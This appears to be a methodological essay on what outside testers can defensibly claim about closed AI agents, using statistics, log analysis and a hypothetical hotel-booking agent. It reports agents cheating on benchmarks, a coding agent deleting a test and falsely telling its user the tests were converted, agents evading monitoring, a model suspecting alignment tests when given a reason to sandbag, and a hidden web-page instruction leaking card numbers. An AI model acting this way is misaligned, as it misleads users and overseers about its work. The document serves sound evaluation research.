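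Companies didn't necessarily ignore the 86% of findings that had no recorded response. A measure such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction counted as a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A vendor that read a report and fixed its agent without saying so would count as not having responded. So, apparently, would a vendor that showed the tester had used the wrong interface, because a rebuttal isn't a mitigation.

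Testers sometimes see improvements that no company has credited to them. After the 2024 election test, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* found that Claude and Llama 2 now correctly included student IDs in their answers about voter identification in North Carolina. This was one of a few incremental improvements, and new training data could have caused it. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* makes the stronger claim that its research substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. Barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots.

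Silent updates make such claims hard to check. If the hotel agent stops overspending a week after a critical report, the vendor may have acted on the report or released an update it had planned for months. If the failures continue, the tester can at least show that the vendor hasn't fixed them. The vendor's public statements don't provide this evidence, so the 86% figure measures companies' openness more than their diligence.

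Governments also acted on few of the findings. The Belfer Center researchers found documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. Their data end in August 2026 and so can't show whether the embedded evaluators who arrived in the autumn have had more influence.

A study comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For a closed agent, a useful rule would require the vendor to reply to a serious finding within a fixed time. The reply would state whether the vendor had reproduced the failure, which version the tester had used, and when any fix went live. A tester could then rerun the bookings after that date.

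## What can an outside evaluator defensibly claim?

An evaluator can answer many of a vendor's objections in advance by claiming no more than the test supports. One good record is enough to show that the agent overspent on 3 November, but showing that it rarely overspends takes hundreds of runs, and an update next week could make that claim false.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that limit what anyone can conclude from testing a closed model.

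A product name doesn't identify a fixed system. To solve this problem, a vendor would have to let users request an exact version, keep it available long enough for others to make comparisons, and give them good reason to trust both promises. The researchers knew of no vendor that did all this. A tester can report the date and approximate version, so readers at least know when they should not assume the same behaviour.

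The researchers see no reliable way for outsiders to work out which part of a product causes a behaviour (the credit assignment problem). A vendor could help by offering the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers control all the other parts.

Most closed products return text and little else, which creates the information restriction problem. To test whether a model can distinguish what is physically possible from what isn't, researchers could give it a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something, then compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. A closed product would only return its own continuation, which may use neither word. Asking for a probability doesn't help much, because the number a model writes may not match the probabilities it computes. A tester could still check whether the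 rooms that a hotel agent calls "90% likely" to be refundable are refundable 90% of the time.

The researchers' verdict depends on what a study is trying to show. The examples in this table apply it to agents.

| Aim | Example | Is a closed model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | The agent booked a room over the limit | Yes |
| Find an answer that others can check | The agent wrote a proof that mathematicians then verified | Yes |
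| Measure behaviour | The agent overspends in 12% of bookings | Only if someone solves the versioning problem |
| Compare models | Model A overspends more than model B | Only if someone also solves the credit assignment problem |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | The model overspends because it loses track of early instructions | Only if someone solves all three problems |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | A particular group of activations causes overspending | No |

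This is stricter than many outside tests require, because the researchers want conclusions that carry over to future behaviour, which a dated statement about last November doesn't need to do. They also accept that, if the versioning problem were solved, evaluators could compare closed models as complete commercial products without knowing why one does better. For example, a traveller choosing between two hotel agents doesn't need to know whether the model or the harness caused the overspending.

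### "It happened once"

To show that the agent booked a 140-euro room for a customer with a 120-euro limit, a tester needs the complete conversation, the time, the account and the app version. An independent record of the action, such as a dummy hotel site's log, also helps. A screenshot of the final message isn't enough, because the customer might have raised the limit earlier.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, Transluce, 2026) contains a good example of this kind of evidence. A coding agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Anyone can read the transcript and agree that this happened, even if the vendor has since changed the agent.

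The strongest objection to a reported failure is that the tester may have tried a thousand times and published only the one that failed. Evaluators can answer it by publishing the number of attempts. One overspend in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%, so a reader learns that the failure can happen but very little about how often.

A rare failure can still matter if someone can cause it deliberately. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an instruction hidden on a web page makes an agent reveal a card number once in 200 attempts, and each attempt costs 50 cents, a thief pays about $100 per card.

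### "It happens at this rate in this dated setup"

If the agent overspends in 12 of 100 independent bookings, the 95% confidence interval for its overspending rate runs from about 7% to 20%. If the tester instead ran 20 tasks five times each, and the results of any two runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs would be equivalent to 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent runs. The interval would then widen to roughly 5% to 27%.

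A tester who rewords the requests until the results look interesting, then reports those results, will also get a misleading rate. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends separate tasks for trying things out, adjusting the setup and producing the final result. As a rule of thumb, it reserves 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. That would leave only 60 to 90 of 300 bookings, so a tester who can't run more may do better to choose natural wording at the start and keep it unchanged.

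The vendor's best objection is that the tasks aren't typical. Suppose half of the 100 bookings were in nearly full cities, and 11 of the 12 overspends happened there. The overspend rate would be 22% in those cities and 2% elsewhere. If only a tenth of customers' bookings are in nearly full cities, customers' overall rate would be 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%. The vendor knows the real mix of bookings, but the tester usually doesn't. By publishing the rate for each type of task, the tester lets anyone with better information about the mix recalculate the overall rate, and challenges the vendor to supply that information.

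There is little official advice on this kind of claim. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The International Network excludes propensity tests, agent tests and the interpretation of results from its guide, though it says many of the guide's practices also suit agents. How often a hotel agent overspends is a propensity, so testers have to adapt advice written mainly for capability tests.

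### Checking the scores against the logs

A score also depends on each run being marked correctly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result can't support most of the conclusions people draw from it. Evaluators should also analyse the logs, which record everything the agent received, each step it took, what it produced and how the grader scored it.

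Logs have revealed scoring errors in both directions. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers in online blogs or looked up a later version of the code they were supposed to fix. Others scored too low because a tool was missing or the grader was faulty. One scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, agents handle airline customers' requests, and one measure is how often they pass five times out of five. The researchers found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on this measure for leading agents.

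Evaluators can also use logs to distinguish failures with very different consequences. An agent that gives up because a hotel's page won't load and an agent that books the wrong week both score zero, but the second has spent the customer's money.

The evaluator's claim determines how carefully the logs need to be read, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise makes defining the purpose the first step. For a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on not missing cases, because a person can easily check the few alarms. When the claim is about a rate, false alarms matter too. Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of overspends but wrongly flags 5% of correct bookings. If it flags 12% of all bookings, the true rate of overspending *r* satisfies 0.90*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.12, so *r* is only 8.2%.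 To make this correction, the evaluator has to compare the grader's decisions with human ones on a sample of runs.

Cheating can raise an agent's score substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes the security company Dreadnode's audit of all 1,518 of its runs of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. In the baseline runs, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In total, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of the logs of a hacking benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different denominators, so Dreadnode's closer reading of its runs may not explain the whole gap.

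OpenAI gives a similar example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the runs and disqualified the successes that came from cheating.

AI graders make such reviews affordable but miss things. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating, tested it against cases people had found by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) includes detectable shortcuts in its tasks, so software can identify an agent that takes one without relying on a judge. A tester with a dummy hotel site could add a staff page that marks any booking as paid, and the site's log would show whether the agent used it.

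Outsiders rarely have the full log of a closed agent. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning in evaluations, but a journalist with a subscription can't demand the same access. The journalist can defensibly report what the agent did, but should be much more cautious about claiming what it intended.

### "Product A does it more than product B"

A comparison of two products is easier to defend if the tester runs both in the same weeks, on the same tasks, in random order. A slow booking site or a busy afternoon then affects both. If one vendor updates its product during the test, the result still describes how the two compared over that period.

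Detecting a small difference between agents requires a large sample. Suppose one agent overspends in 4% of bookings and another in 8%. With 100 bookings each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, a tester needs about 550 bookings with each agent.

The losing vendor will probably object that the setup favoured its rival. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of comparison that readers often confuse. In a controlled comparison, every system gets the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses. In the other kind, each system gets the setup that brings out its best performance, and the report should say so. Consumer tests need a third kind, in which the tester types the same request into each product as sold, with its default settings, so any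 difference between the harnesses is part of the result.

OpenAI suggests its own program, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. It also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, anyone can inspect its code, and a bare interface can understate what a model can do. But a model may do best in the harness its vendor built. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that vendors' later training makes models perform worse in open-source harnesses. Running every model in Codex, in a rival's harness and in an independent one would show how much the ranking depends on the harness.

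Some of OpenAI's advice does not favour the company. For example, OpenAI tells evaluators to use the strongest realistic setup when they test for dangerous abilities, which tends to make its models look more dangerous. It cites a British test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

### A headline about cheating

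In December 2026 the press reported results from the benchmark Gray Swan uses to measure how often agents cheat. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wrote in the headline that "OpenAI and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios.

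There were only 25 scenarios, so 0.8% is equivalent to a fifth of one scenario. Gray Swan defines the figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. An agent would score 4.0% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. A customer could avoid the problem in the first case by not giving the agent that kind of task, but not in the second. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

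The scores are also less precise than a ranking suggests. According to Faisal, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, by 0.3 points, which means little if their intervals are even roughly as wide. The benchmark's 20 models form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally prone to cheating, a tester who compared every pair at the usual 5% threshold would expect nine or ten "significant" differences by chance.

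The gap between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too big to be due to chance. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model from these companies. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, worse than Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

A defensible version of the headline would be:

> On Gray Swan's private test of 25 scenarios, as published in early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan wrote and scored the scenarios, says it paid for the tests itself, and sells evaluations to AI developers. The figures don't estimate how often either model cheats in customers' own work.

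A longer version would add the harness, the interval for each score, and the measurement date, which Gray Swan gives with each chart. It would still leave out the claim that one model is "ten times more honest". If the 0.8% came from, say, two runs in 250, one more cheating run would raise it to 1.2% and reduce the ratio from ten to less than seven.

### "It has become more common"

To show that an agent has changed, an evaluator needs two measurements with everything except the agent kept the same. That includes the tasks, as the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed, and the grader. If the grader is also a closed model, its vendor may update it between the two measurements, so the evaluator should save the first set of transcripts and grade it together with the second.

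When a tester reports that an agent got worse, the hardest objection to answer is that the world changed instead. It helps to run a control, an open-weight model with fixed weights in a fixed harness, on the same tasks each time the closed agent is tested. Suppose the closed agent overspends in 4% of 400 bookings in March and 10% of 400 in June, a rise of six points, or 3.3 standard errors. Suppose the control's rate also rises, from 5% to 8%, perhaps because prices rose and fewer rooms were within the limit. The closed agent's rise then exceeds the control's by only three points, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The tester can report that overspending became more common in the June test, but not that the agent got worse.

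An evaluator who has to change the test setup can rerun the old systems on the new one, but only while those systems are still available. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and remeasured models, which OpenAI notes with approval.

### "It does not happen"

No number of successful runs can prove that an agent never overspends, but it can limit how often it does. If the agent overspends with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

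1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of runs approximates the bound well, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. With a bound of 1%, an agent that makes a million bookings could overspend on 10,000 of them and still have a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test. The bound applies only to the version tested and to bookings like those in the test.

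It also depends on assumptions that are easy to break.

| The 300 runs without a recorded failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|
| Independent runs, and the tester would have caught every overspend | 1.0% |
| The tester misses one overspend in five | 1.2% |
| The agent recognises half the runs as tests and never overspends in those | 2.0% |
| 30 tasks run ten times each, where all ten runs of a task always turn out the same way | 9.5% |

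Test recognition is the strongest objection, because the tester usually can't measure it. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the threat. The good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem from the scores alone. The International Network says that measuring awareness a model doesn't mention is still an open research problem.

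An outside tester can remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested. A dummy hotel site needs believable photographs, reviews and prices, and the requests should read like a customer's, without labels such as "test case 14". Removing these clues doesn't show that the agent mistook the test for real use.

Records of real use avoid the problem. Zhang looked at 8,600 real coding sessions that nobody had set up as tests of honesty, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's staff and systems. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. But few outsiders can collect such records, and the people who contribute them may not be typical customers.

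An evaluator can defensibly claim that "we found no overspending in 300 bookings of these kinds between 9 and 20 November, so the rate for such bookings was probably below 1%". To claim that "the agent respects spending limits", the evaluator would need the vendor's own records of real bookings.

### "This component causes it"

To show what causes a behaviour, a tester has to change one component and keep the rest the same. Outsiders can do this only with the parts they control, such as the wording of a request, the content of a dummy website or their own harness.

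Kouremetis did this by varying the instructions. Telling the models not to cheat, and then spelling out prohibited behaviour and consequences, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is good evidence about the effect of the prompts on this set of models. The evidence that the stricter prompts increased cheating in four models is weaker, because each model had 23 runs under each prompt and an increase of a run or two could be chance.

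Someone testing a hotel-booking agent could randomly choose whether each request states the spending limit once or repeats it at the end. If the agent overspends in 30 of 250 bookings when the limit appears once and 15 of 250 when it is repeated, the six-percentage-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors. Because the wording is random, a silent update in the middle of the test affects both groups about equally. The tester can claim that repeating the limit reduced overspending in this test, even without knowing anything about the model.

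Outside tests can show that an agent behaves differently in two settings without showing which hidden part is responsible. Suppose the agent overspends in 12% of bookings in the app and 4% through the programming interface with the tester's harness. The system prompt may be the cause, but the harness, the router and the filters probably differ too, so the vendor can always object that the tester has blamed the wrong one. The evidence supports only the claim that the app overspends more often than the tester's setup on the same model name. The tester can add that the system prompt is a possible cause, as a hypothesis for the vendor to test.

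An evaluator inside the company may be able to explain more by running the product with one part replaced. But if the vendor redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's, readers still have to trust the explanation.

### How long a result lasts

Most readers will treat a published rate as current, which assumes that the agent hasn't changed since the test. If changes happen independently and at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of no change in *t* years is e^(−*λt*). The field study of 189 endpoints found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. At that rate, the chance of no change is about 81% after 90 days and about 42% after a year.

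These percentages are only illustrative for any one vendor. The study pooled ten providers, and nearly all the changes it found were to open-weight models served by third parties. Averaging also hides differences between endpoints. If half of them never changed and the other half changed 1.72 times a year, the average would still be 0.86, but 59% of endpoints would go a year without changing, not 42%. Changes also aren't evenly spread over time; Claude Code had three harmful ones in six weeks.

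The result also varies greatly with the rate a tester assumes.

| Assumed rate | Changes per year | Chance of no change in 90 days | Chance of no change in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper limit for OpenAI's own endpoints in the field study | 0.43 | 90% | 65% |
| Average of all endpoints in the study | 0.86 | 81% | 42% |
| Major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 5 | 29% | 0.7% |

A consumer agent's true rate of change is probably higher than the endpoint rates, which leave out changes to its system prompt, harness and tools. But many changes don't affect the behaviour in question; an update to the agent's tone, for example, may not alter its spending. The table therefore gives the chance that the product is the same, rather than the chance that the finding still holds.

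### A model claim

The following claim is about an invented product, but a real one could follow the same pattern.

> Between 9 and 20 November 2026, we asked the hotel agent in the vendor's iPhone app to make 300 different bookings, each with a stated price limit. It exceeded the limit in 36 of them (12%; 95% confidence interval 9% to 16%). We used three new accounts on the standard paid plan, with memory off, all other settings unchanged and the app's own harness. The app stayed on version 8.2 throughout, but we can't rule out changes on the vendor's servers. We typed every request by hand, ran each booking once and used a dummy hotel site with fixed rooms and prices. We decided before the first run that a booking would fail if the final price in the site's log was above the limit. Two people read the conversations for all 36 failures and 60 of the other bookings, and changed no scores.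 The total excludes four further attempts that ended in technical errors. We bought the accounts ourselves and told the vendor nothing until testing ended. We sent it all 36 conversations on 23 November, and it replied on 30 November that it had released a fix on the 27th, which we haven't tested. Our results don't cover business accounts, the API or real hotel sites, and we don't know which part of the product caused the overspending.

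The full claim takes about a minute to read, and a newspaper could still use the headline "Hotel agent broke spending limits in 12% of test bookings in November". The tester should give the vendor the conversations only after the last run, because a vendor that gets them earlier could fix the agent before the test ends.

The claim includes the test dates and account type, which are missing from OpenAI's list of what evaluation standards should require. That list covers the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, budget and checks for cheating and other distortions, subject to security and confidentiality. Leaving out the dates suits a vendor whose products change without notice, because an undated result is easier to dismiss as out of date. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs.

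The Network also advises testers to compare early results with the vendor's published scores, and to investigate any large discrepancy in case the provider is serving a degraded model. This is a good way to catch mistakes in the setup. But if the tester finds none, the discrepancy is a finding, and the tester shouldn't adjust the test until the results match the vendor's scores.

### When to retest

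If the vendor announces a relevant change or says it has fixed the problem, or if a lightweight monitor flags a possible change, a tester should repeat the test before anyone restates the result in the present tense. The result also needs an expiry date, because vendors don't announce every change and monitors miss some.

To set a time limit, the tester decides how sure readers need to be that the product is unchanged. If that probability is *q* and the product changes *λ* times a year on average, the limit is −ln(*q*)/*λ* years. At 0.86 changes a year, the limit is 95 days for an 80% chance of no change and 22 days for a 95% chance. At GPT-4o's rate of five major updates a year, the limit for an 80% chance is 16 days. A tester who knows nothing about a vendor's habits could use 90 days for an ordinary consumer report and three weeks for an agent that handles large payments.

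The retest should reuse the original tasks and add some new ones. If the 36 failures in the example claim fall to 33, the tester can extend the claim to the date of the retest. If they fall to five, the tester should publish both results with their dates, because customers who used the agent in November may still want refunds.
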